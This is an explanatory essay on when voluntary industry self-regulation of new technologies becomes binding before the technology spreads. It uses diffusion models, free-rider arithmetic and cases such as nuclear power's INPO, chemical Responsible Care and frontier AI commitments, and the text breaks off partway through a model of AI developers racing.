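# Voluntary Self-Regulation of New Technologies: When It Becomes Binding Before the Technology Spreads, and When It Fails

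## Voluntary rules, binding law and the spread of a technology

Self-regulation means that the members of a profession or industry write, monitor and enforce their own rules. Advertisers, stockbrokers and lawyers do this, as have scientists worried about their own experiments. It is attractive for new technologies because the people who build a technology usually understand it long before a legislature does and can agree on a rule in months. But an industry that polices itself has reasons to keep its failures quiet, and a rule without penalties does little to restrain people who would otherwise behave badly.

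In supervised self-regulation, a private body writes and enforces the rules, the law recognises that body, and a public agency oversees it. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms have to join and that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency for the securities markets. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* points out that such bodies make binding law for their own industries. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot leave and go on trading as before, so the rules are not voluntary even though a private body writes them.

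Lawyers also distinguish hard law from soft law. In *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, Thierer (2020) defines hard law as binding law that the state issues formally, by accepted procedures. Soft law covers looser instruments, such as agency guidance, codes of conduct, industry standards and certification schemes, which are not as enforceable. Thierer treats soft law as a continuum and warns against seeing an either-or choice, since officials often start or steer the talks that produce a voluntary code.

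Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first holders to others. Analysts can measure it by users, makers or copies, and the choice matters. Hundreds of millions of people fly in airliners, but only a handful of companies build them. By contrast, anyone with a computer can copy a program and pass it on. According to Margan's article for actuaries, *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, industrial technologies took years or decades to reach much of their market, partly because their makers sold them to large institutions. Digital technologies go straight to individuals and small firms and spread much faster.

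### How hard a rule is to ignore

The binding force of a rule is how hard it is to ignore. It has four steps.

| Step | Everyday example | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared norm | People queue at a bus stop | Others disapprove |
| Code with peer sanctions | An amateur football league bans dangerous tackles | The league suspends the player |
| Condition of money or market access | A bank lends on a house only if the buyer insures it | The buyer gets no loan |
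| Statute or regulation | A town sets a speed limit | The driver pays a fine or loses the licence |

The legal scholar McAllister identifies three ways public bodies can make private rules more binding: they write a private standard into public regulation, endorse an industry's self-regulation, or rely on independent third parties to check compliance.

Whether a voluntary rule became law is too coarse a test, because the steps describe kinds of rule, and how strongly a particular rule binds depends on who enforces it. Safety guidelines can bind a laboratory that needs to follow them to keep its public grants, because its funder reads its applications, knows where it is and can stop the money. A statute that prosecutors hardly ever use can have much less effect. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how the wording of an American computer-crime law could be read to cover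 an employee who checked private email at work against company policy. In 2021 the Supreme Court observed that on such a reading "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals". For nearly all of them, the prohibition had no practical effect, even though it was in a statute.

A voluntary norm can restrain people more than a regulation with real penalties. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes an example of each. In the 1970s, biologists in both university and company laboratories kept to a voluntary pause on certain genetic experiments. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, in breach of ministry regulations. Other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. The scientist went to prison, but the regulations had not prevented the experiment.

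### Acting too early and acting too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they can see the harms, but by then "control has become costly and slow", a phrase from his book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

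The motor car shows how the Collingridge dilemma arises. Scientists did not work out how exhaust fumes produce smog until the 1950s, when millions of cars were already on the road. A rule on exhausts in 1905 would have cost very little, but nobody would have known what it should require. By the time anyone knew, carmakers had factories to protect and drivers had arranged their working lives around the car. Collingridge called this accumulation of commitments entrenchment.

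Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised preferring decisions that people can cheaply reverse, and Genus and Stirling complain that many writers who cite his dilemma skip this advice. Following it means keeping several technical options open and favouring many small units over a few huge ones that take years to build, which gives up some economies of scale. Collingridge was vaguer about politics. He did not explain how to decide who counts as an affected party, or how such people would get a hearing against powerful interests. His advice suggests one argument for voluntary rules in a technology's first years, which is that the people who wrote them can change them without an act of parliament.

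Larry Downes described the "pacing problem" in *The Laws of Disruption*: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) repeats the line. Writers often confuse this problem with Collingridge's dilemma, but the dilemma would remain even if a legislature could act overnight, because legislators would still not know what to forbid.

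Law is slow for several reasons, some of them good. Margan notes that regulators often wait on purpose, because many inventions fail and writing a rule for a product nobody buys wastes effort. Other delays are self-inflicted. Dickinson describes how American agencies must produce so many analyses, and prepare for so many lawsuits, that they avoid writing rules at all, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification.

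Some companies also exploit the delay. Margan describes firms that enter a market where the law is unclear or hostile and grow as fast as they can, until their customers form a lobby and a ban becomes politically difficult. This strategy is nicknamed "Travis's law", after Travis Kalanick, the former head of the ride-hailing company Uber. The pace at which a technology spreads is therefore not always independent of the institutions trying to keep up with it, because a firm may launch quickly in order to get ahead of them.

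### The objection that early rules can be wrong rules

Dickinson rejects the assumption behind talk of a race, that an early rule is worth having. Legislators who act on a new technology have to guess at its future, and Dickinson argues that their guesses can lock in early designs and protect the companies already in the market. One of Dickinson's examples is a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social networks to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state. Dickinson would leave most new problems to general law on fraud, injury, property and contract, which judges can adapt case by case.

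The longest example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mentioned above. Congress passed it in 1986 with a narrow target, skilled intruders who broke into sensitive computer systems. A 1996 act extended it to nearly every machine connected to the internet. Employers began to use it in disputes with disloyal staff, and prosecutors gained wide discretion over whom to charge. Lower courts disagreed for decades about what "exceeding authorized access" meant. The Supreme Court settled the point in 2021, thirty-five years after the law passed. It held, by six votes to three, that a person with permission to use a database does not break this part of the law by using it for a bad purpose.

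The story is strong evidence that mistakes in statutes last a long time, but weaker evidence that early rules are bad. The original act was fairly narrow, and much of the damage came from an extension that Congress passed when computers were already common. The offending phrase was also broad and open-ended, and Dickinson recommends broad wording elsewhere, though for laws that don't single out a technology. The objection to early rules doesn't apply equally to voluntary codes and statutes. A professional society can correct a bad code at its next meeting, while it may take decades for a court to correct a bad statute. The danger that established firms will write rules to suit themselves is at least as great with voluntary codes as with statutes.

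The legal scholar Fairfield is more hopeful about law's speed. Fairfield argues that law is itself a tool for managing changes in human behaviour, and that people can overhaul it to keep up if they start now. Neither author removes the difficulty of judging historical cases, because a rule that bound everyone in time may still have been a mistake, and a late one may have been better for the delay.

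### The claim and its three rivals

The dilemma and the pacing problem together suggest that voluntary rules last when people build institutions faster than the technology spreads. At the start, a few people hold the technology, most of them know one another, and a promise among them covers nearly everything done with it. An institution with staff, money and the power to refuse takes years to build. If it is working before the number of holders grows rapidly, newcomers find a rule already in place. Otherwise, they arrive having promised nothing, and the original promise covers a shrinking share of what people do with the technology.

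The claim is plausible and can be tested against history. If it is right, speed should separate the successes from the failures, whatever else differs between them. Three other explanations compete with it.

One possibility is that whether a technology can be governed depends on how many points of control it has. A point of control is a person, firm or institution that the technology must pass through and that can refuse it, such as a funder, a supplier or an exchange. If this is right, a technology can spread very fast and remain governable, so long as it keeps passing through only a few such points. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that checks Collingridge's dilemma against some forty years of experience, supports this with evidence from civil nuclear power and aviation. Engineers could not fully predict how these complicated systems would fail, but control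 was strong because competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or, in aviation, worked with highly standardised designs. Scientific research has a similar advantage, since public funders can attach conditions to grants and the researchers form small, closely connected networks. Vermeer's comparison of four technologies also supports this, since governments have found physical things, such as nuclear material, far easier to control than knowledge or code.

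Another rival explanation emphasizes the threat of stricter state rules if self-regulation fails. Political scientists call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy", and Thierer similarly observes that soft law often develops "in the shadow of hard law". On this account, firms keep their promises while they believe that a legislature will otherwise step in, and neglect them when that belief fades. How fast the technology spreads matters only if it changes what firms expect the state to do.

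The last rival explanation is the actual size of the hazard. People may accept restraint when the danger is large and plain, and drop it when the danger turns out to be small. *Social Control of Technological Risks* provides only indirect evidence on this, because it deals more with how well people understand a harm than with how big it is. When a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, regulation usually lagged and then caught up. Control was slower and more contentious when scientists had to discover a new kind of harm, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do to the ozone layer. The article concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does.

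These explanations are hard to separate because the conditions behind them tend to occur together. Nuclear reactors spread slowly, have few operators, and frighten people enough that few politicians oppose strict control. Their safety record fits all four explanations, so it is not evidence for one over another. Cases where some conditions hold without the others are more useful, such as a product that sells by the million but comes from a few factories.

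A further problem is that almost any rule will seem to have worked if the activity was never very dangerous. *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges this doubt about its own successes, because where nobody could estimate an experiment's risk beforehand, the absence of a disaster could also be due to luck.

### The cases

Six cases serve as tests, each with a different lever behind the rule.

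- **Recombinant DNA:** in the 1970s biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms paused some of their own experiments while they worked out safety rules, which public funders then made a condition of research money.
- **Securities trading:** American stock exchanges and brokers wrote rules for themselves long before federal law, in the 1930s, put private rule-makers under a public agency.
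- **Encryption:** the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, the mathematical methods that keep messages secret, while programmers elsewhere obtained or wrote it anyway.
- **Consumer drones:** model-aircraft hobbyists had flown under club rules for decades when shops began to sell cheap camera drones to people who belonged to no club.
- **Gene synthesis:** companies that make DNA to order agreed to check what their customers were ordering, which turned the supplier into the point of control.
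- **Frontier AI:** the developers of the most capable AI models have published safety commitments, and governments are still deciding how much of them to make binding.

Encryption differs from the other cases because its export controls were state rules from the start, not rules that a profession wrote for itself. Vermeer does record one voluntary element, talks after 1979 in which academics came to accept a limited national-security review of cryptography research, but the government was already treating encryption as a matter for arms-export law. The case therefore offers little evidence about how a voluntary rule becomes binding. It mainly tests how well existing binding rules work on a technology that anyone can copy.

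## How to measure whether rules arrive in time

The claim is that voluntary rules last when people build institutions faster than a technology spreads. Testing it on a historical case requires measuring both processes in the same unit, and years are the obvious choice. For the institution, this mostly means finding the dates when people made a promise and when somebody first enforced it. For the technology, it requires a model of how inventions spread.

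### The S-shaped curve

A graph of how many people have taken up a successful invention usually looks like a stretched S. A few people try it, then many do within a short time, and finally the hold-outs trickle in. The American sociologist Everett Rogers made this pattern famous in a book first published in 1962. Rogers thought that most people decide by watching others, so each adopter makes the next one more likely. According to Stanford University's *Diffusion of Innovations, by Everett Rogers (1995)*, a summary of a later edition, adoption becomes rapid after about 10 to 25 per cent of a group has joined. Economists were using the curve before Rogers. Zvi Griliches fitted it in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo recount in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*

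The usual formula for the S is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

N(t) is the number of adopters at time t, measured in years. K is the ceiling, the number who will ever adopt. The growth rate per year is r, and m is the midpoint, the moment when half of K have adopted. The constant e is about 2.718. The same curve can be written as a rate of change:

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

The left side is the number of new adopters per year. On the right, each existing adopter brings in r new ones a year, and the bracket reduces this by the share of people who have already joined. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) uses this form to explain why early growth is nearly exponential. While N is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1, so the number of adopters grows by a nearly constant percentage and doubles about every 0.69/r years.

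Rogers's threshold of 10 to 25 per cent seems to conflict with this, because percentage growth on the logistic curve is fastest at the start. But doubling from ten users to twenty attracts no attention. A technology that starts with one in a thousand of its eventual users doubles more than six times before it reaches 10 per cent of them.

The logistic curve needs some first adopters to get going and gives no account of where they came from. Frank Bass supplied one in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), and tested it on sales of eleven household goods. In the same notation, the Bass model is:

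dN/dt = (p + q × N/K) × (K − N)

The last bracket is the number of people who have not yet adopted. Their yearly adoption rate has two parts. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers outside influences, such as advertising, and does not depend on how many people have already adopted. The coefficient of imitation, q, is multiplied by the share who have. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve with r equal to q.

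When p is large, sales start fast, so rule-makers don't get a slow early period in which to act. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) gives the example of a home temperature control with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a market of 16 million. Its sales would start at a rate of 1.6 million a year, before any buyer imitates another.

Even for a single product, such as solar panels, q can vary widely between countries. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (Bunea, Della Posta and colleagues, 2019) fitted a version of the model to 26 countries and estimated q at 0.47 for Belgium and 0.16 for Australia. At those rates, imitation alone would have doubled early installations about every year and a half in Belgium and every four years and four months in Australia.

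Early figures show a technology's growth rate fairly well but its ceiling hardly at all, as Sandberg and colleagues show. An earlier study of solar panels, with data up to 2006, concluded that the markets in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain had matured. By the time Bunea and colleagues wrote, more than 95 per cent of the world's solar capacity had been installed after 2007. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, so an official who relies on one will tend to expect growth to stop too soon. The growth rate is more useful here, because an institution with limited staff usually has more work than it can handle long before a technology reaches its ceiling.

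### Coverage, control window and build-up time

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that passes through actors who follow the rule:

coverage = activity of actors who follow the rule / all relevant activity

The formula measures the share of activity covered, not the share of firms. If eight firms out of ten sign a code and those eight do 95 per cent of the business, coverage is 95 per cent. Activity is often very concentrated. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, analyse figures for 2023 in which about 90 per cent of the computing power used to train notable AI models went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. The number of users is also a poor guide to activity because it leaves out how intensively they use a technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that the spread of technologies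 no longer follows the logistic curve once the data include intensity of use.

The control window is the period during which enough activity still passes through points of control for a rule to work. "Enough" has to be a number fixed in advance, such as 90 per cent. Otherwise people can call the window open whenever a rule worked and closed whenever it failed, and the theory can never be proved wrong.

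Build-up time is the number of years from the first voluntary rule to the first enforced binding rule. It is often long even for an established agency. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that standards issued from 1981 to 2010 took the federal workplace safety agency between 15 months and 19 years, and more than seven years on average. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee put the average at seven years and nine months, with over a quarter of the rules taking more than ten years. These averages count only finished rules, so they make the agency look faster than it is. According to the same testimony, workers were still dying in dust explosions nearly six years after federal accident investigators had asked for a rule.

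Rules then arrive in time only if the build-up time is shorter than the control window. This assumes that both periods start on the same day. If practitioners write their first voluntary rule three years after the technology has left its first holders, they have three years less for the build-up, whereas writing it before the technology leaves gives them extra time.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Ten actors hold a technology at the start, and an institution can keep track of at most 100. Growth is exponential, and the institution needs eight years to write and enforce a binding rule. The control window is

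W = d × log₂(C / N₀)

where W is the window in years, d is the doubling time, C is the number of actors the institution can track, and N₀ is the number at the start. The logarithm counts how many doublings it takes to get from N₀ to C. From 10 to 100 takes about 3.3.

| | Actors double every year | Actors double every four years | Users double every year, but all depend on five suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
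| Actors to track at the start | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Actors to track after 8 years | 2,560 | 40 | 5 |
| Control window | 3.3 years | 13.3 years | Open while the suppliers stay few |
| Does an 8-year build-up fit? | No | Yes | Yes |

If the number of actors doubles every year, the institution can track only 100 of 2,560 when its rule takes effect. Coverage is at most 4 per cent if all actors are equally active.

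More staff would help little. If the number of actors doubled every year, an institution that could track 1,000 actors instead of 100 would gain only 3.3 years, and a rule that takes eight years to build up would still arrive too late. Slowing the growth helps much more, because the window lengthens in proportion to the doubling time. An eight-year build-up fits within the window if the doubling time is longer than about two years and five months. If only 80 actors could ever hold the technology, the window would never close, because the institution can already track 100.

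In the third column, users still double every year, but the lever is different. Each user must buy something essential from one of five suppliers, so the institution only has to watch those five. The growth that matters is therefore in the number of actors a rule must cover, and that number can stay flat while the number of users grows rapidly. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, contains an extreme real case. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, yet a single company ran it.

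This arrangement lasts only while users need the suppliers. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) claims that nobody can control a technology that becomes a hundred times cheaper in five years. That is too strong if the cheaper product still comes from the same five firms, but much more plausible if falling costs let users make the product themselves or let hundreds of new suppliers open. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes this process for AI and suggests instead controlling the laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA that a malicious person would still need in order to act on what they learned from a model.

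Rule writers also have some influence over how many actors a rule covers. When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, developers had released about 30 AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165, which implies a doubling about every year and a half. But if a rule applied only to models trained with at least a tenth as many operations as the largest model so far, they expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload constant by releasing older models from the rule, even though they are as capable as before.

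### What the measure misses

Researchers often have to choose the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a 1973 General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on American roads around 1900. Their statistical method estimates when each country first adopted a technology, and it sometimes gives dates before the invention. They kept only the 57 per cent of estimates that were plausible and precise. If the control window is three or four years, a two-year error in the starting date can change whether rules count as having arrived in time.

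Selection is a more serious problem. Most of what is known about diffusion comes from products that succeeded, which Lilien and colleagues call a success bias. Studies of self-regulation have a similar bias, because historians write about technologies that spread and frightened people, and rarely about a code that a trade association adopted for a product nobody bought. Statistics are unlikely to correct for this, because with six cases and four competing explanations almost any pattern could be chance. A single case can still weaken a theory, for instance if a rule held although the technology had spread long before anyone enforced it.

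How much coverage is enough depends on the harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule covers 99 per cent of 10,000 users, and that each of the remaining 100 has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident each year. The chance of at least one accident is then about 10 per cent in any year and 63 per cent over ten years. That is a great success if the accident is a drone landing in a neighbour's garden but badly inadequate if it is a pandemic, though still far better than having no rule, which would make an accident almost certain every year. The real risk is probably higher, because people who mean harm have the strongest reason to avoid the rule. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that North Korea built up its nuclear capacity partly through illegal supply networks, but the paper still regards the nuclear regime as proof that such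 control is possible. It also suggests that limits on computing power might determine when people get a capability rather than whether they do, so a leaky rule can be worth having for the delay.

Finally, rules can change how fast a technology spreads. According to WIPO, genetically modified cotton reached 80 per cent of the relevant cropland in about ten years in the United States and in five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years from discovery to approval. Where a technology spread slowly and rules arrived in time, the rules may be the reason it spread slowly. But strict rules in one country can also shorten their own control window by sending customers to foreign suppliers, who then grow faster than they otherwise would have.

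### Four figures for each case

Four figures are enough to set a historical case against the condition:

1. The year the technology left its first holders, meaning the first year in which outsiders could use it without the help of the people who developed it.
2. The year of the first voluntary rule.
3. The year of the first enforced binding rule. An unused statute does not count, but an enforced condition on funding does.
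4. An estimate of coverage at the date of that binding rule.

Subtracting the second figure from the third gives the build-up time, and comparing the first two shows whether the practitioners had a head start. Coverage is the least certain of the four figures, since hardly anyone recorded it at the time. For most technologies it has to be a rough range, with a note of whether it is a share of laboratories, trades, aircraft or orders.

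## Why people keep voluntary rules, and why they stop

For years before anyone can enforce a voluntary rule, the people who keep it lose money or time, and no court will punish those who break it. Some rules have nonetheless lasted for decades, while firms have signed others and carried on much as before.

### When one firm's accident harms all of them

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies with no connection to the plant suffered too. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. King and Lenox compare the industry's reputation to a shared fishing ground,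 which every firm uses and any firm can spoil.

A shared reputation gives careful firms a reason to want rules for careless ones. It also helps explain where industry codes appear. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. But a firm can want a rule for its whole industry and still prefer not to follow it.

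### The free-rider problem in numbers

Suppose an industry has ten equal firms. Working carefully costs a firm £3 million a year. Each careful firm improves the industry's reputation enough to bring in £10 million a year, which all ten firms share equally, careful or not. Every firm therefore receives £1 million a year for each careful firm, including itself if it is careful.

| One firm's yearly gain | Nine others are careful | Five others are careful | No others are careful |
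|---|---|---|---|
| It is careful | £7 million | £3 million | −£2 million |
| It cuts corners | £9 million | £5 million | £0 |

Whatever the others do, each firm earns £2 million more by cutting corners, because it saves £3 million and loses only its own £1 million share of the benefit its care would have brought. If all ten firms cut corners, each earns nothing instead of the £7 million it would have earned had they all taken care.

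A penalty of more than £2 million would deter cutting corners if inspectors caught every offender. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed £4 million.

Large firms have more reason to be careful than small ones. Suppose a firm's care costs it £3 million and is worth £10 million to the industry as a whole. A firm that received 40 per cent of the benefit would gain £4 million, so it would be careful even if nobody else was. A newcomer that received 1 per cent would gain only £100,000. The economist Mancur Olson made the general point in 1965, and King and Lenox apply it to the chemical company DuPont.

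### Making carelessness expensive

Small groups often keep their rules without formal penalties. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the economic literature, reports that ostracism is generally enough where members keep meeting face to face and none is too powerful. Diamond traders are a standard example.

In larger groups, exclusion works only if membership is worth having. Brokerage firms have to belong to FINRA, but a chemical company can leave its trade association and keep selling chemicals. However, when membership is valuable, insiders can use the rules to keep rivals out or to stop them competing on price. Ogus gives the example of professions that banned their members from advertising. Competition law therefore often limits the penalties that firms can impose on one another.

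The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has had unusually strong ways to influence its members. American power companies founded it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, motivated by their shared reputation. They recognised that "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility", according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

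INPO's inspectors, who include experts from other power companies, examine how a plant runs and watch its control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which INPO helped to write, the inspectors rate the plant from 1 to 5 and the company's chief executive hears the result at a meeting. In its first fifteen years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed specific safety problems. The rating also affects what a plant pays the industry's collective insurer, according to 2010 testimony by INPO's president reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

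Insurance also gives the companies a direct stake in one another's conduct. Devanney, who writes an opinion blog on nuclear power, argues that federal liability law made American nuclear plants insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The threat of NRC action backs up INPO's oversight. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The link between the two bodies is most formal in training, where the NRC has had its own rule since 1993 and accepts that the standards INPO upholds through accreditation meet that rule.

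In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible annual output, and by 2010 the figure was about 91 per cent. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. These figures come from INPO's president, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the power companies joined, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. INPO also had advantages that few industries share. Rees pointed out that it dealt with a small number of companies, and that government regulation had reduced competition between them.

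### The same idea without penalties

The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with a programme called Responsible Care. The industry's main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The codes contained more than a hundred management practices but set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but decided by how much, and saving office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

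In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded and only 17 per cent of those answered all nine.

King and Lenox measured the programme's effect with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and programme members owned about a third of the plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a particular size and type would normally emit in a given year, and classed plants that emitted more as dirty for their kind.

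Large, well-known firms were more likely to join, as the shared-reputation account predicts, but so were firms that polluted more than similar firms. These dirtier firms may have joined to hide their poor performance among the other members, although some may have wanted to learn from better performers. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly gap was 0.045 on King and Lenox's scale, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left. In a separate analysis of total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 and members' by less than 2. The industry's toxicity-weighted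 emissions nearly halved over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even if the programme had caused none of them.

### More pollution, fewer accidents

Firms that join a programme may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey may lead its owner to join, which also makes the owner's plant in Louisiana a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

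Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase amounts to about four years of lost progress. Its size is uncertain, because an earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average change in pollution per employee in most tests and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in a few. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

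The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 per cent. When they matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate was 0.66 per 100 plants a year.

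There are reasons to be cautious about the larger figure. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran show that members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The benefit appears only after correcting for which firms joined, and that correction implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year if their firms had not joined, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The result was also significant only at the 10 per cent level. Li and colleagues, using a similar method, found no significant effect between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other firms had caught up by then.

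If both findings hold, the explanation is probably that firms kept the parts of the code that paid for themselves. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents cheaply by paying attention, that workers want safe plants anyway, and that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals on the register, so a firm gained little by reducing them.

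From 2005 the trade association required outside auditors to certify every member. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The auditors certified management practices, so a plant could presumably pass without emitting less. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King is more positive about the later programme, citing research suggesting that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

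Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, is evidence against the view that how fast a technology spreads decides whether voluntary rules last. Chemical manufacturing was an old industry with expensive plants, and nothing in it was spreading too fast for an institution to keep up. The programme ran for sixteen years before certification became compulsory, and its rule was weak throughout, at least on pollution.

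### A weak rule to keep out a strong one

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used the trade association's confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. But the ten-firm example shows how the threat of regulation can also make firms behave better.

Suppose legislators will pass a law costing every firm £5 million a year unless at least six of the ten are careful. If exactly six are careful, none of them wants to stop, because a firm that did would save £3 million but lose £1 million in reputation and bring on the £5 million law. The other four keep cutting corners, because the industry has met the target without them. The economists Dawson and Segerson reached a similar conclusion about pollution agreements, in which enough firms comply to keep the scheme credible while others free-ride.

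This arrangement depends on how likely firms think the law is to pass. Each of the six gains £2 million by dropping the rule and risks £5 million, so it stays careful only while it puts the chance of the law above 40 per cent. If firms come to doubt that the law will pass, the rule can collapse even though its wording hasn't changed. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe regulators in Japan and Europe who threaten stricter rules to get firms into voluntary programmes.

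In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett examined whether the public gains when firms restrain themselves to prevent a strict law. In their model, citizens must spend time and money to get a law passed, so firms can offer just enough restraint to make a campaign not worthwhile. Suppose a strict law would be worth £10 million to the public and the campaign would cost £6 million, leaving a net gain of £4 million. The public would do better to accept a voluntary rule worth £5 million. The firms may also do better, since the weaker rule costs them less. The economists also found that firms cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, as one would expect if firms were responding to a threat.

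The public loses if firms do not keep the rule. If a rule worth £5 million on paper delivers only £1 million, people have given up a net gain of £4 million for it, and they may not find out. They also lose if legislators would have passed the law without a campaign, because they get £5 million of benefit instead of £10 million. The more a campaign costs, the weaker the rule firms can use to prevent it. If a campaign cost £9 million, a rule worth little more than £1 million would be enough. A voluntary rule that prevents a law also lengthens the build-up time, because it removes the pressure for binding rules.

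### Newcomers and races

Firms that enter an industry later often have little reputation to lose. INPO faces this problem now, as new companies design reactors. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive warned that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, would create difficulties for the entire industry. INPO already works with many of the newcomers but has had little communication with others, many of which are developing very small reactors. Newcomers that seek an ordinary NRC licence will have to meet the training rule. Others are seeking authorisation from the Department of Energy instead, and INPO has not yet settled its role there.

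Careful firms can also lose business to faster or cheaper rivals. A DNA supplier that pays to check orders, for example, risks losing customers to a competitor that does not. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled this kind of race among AI companies in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They suggest that the model also fits other races, such as those for patents.

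In the model two developers compete for a large prize. A safe developer works at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed, s. Unsafe work carries a probability p of a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. The pair therefore does better by being safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

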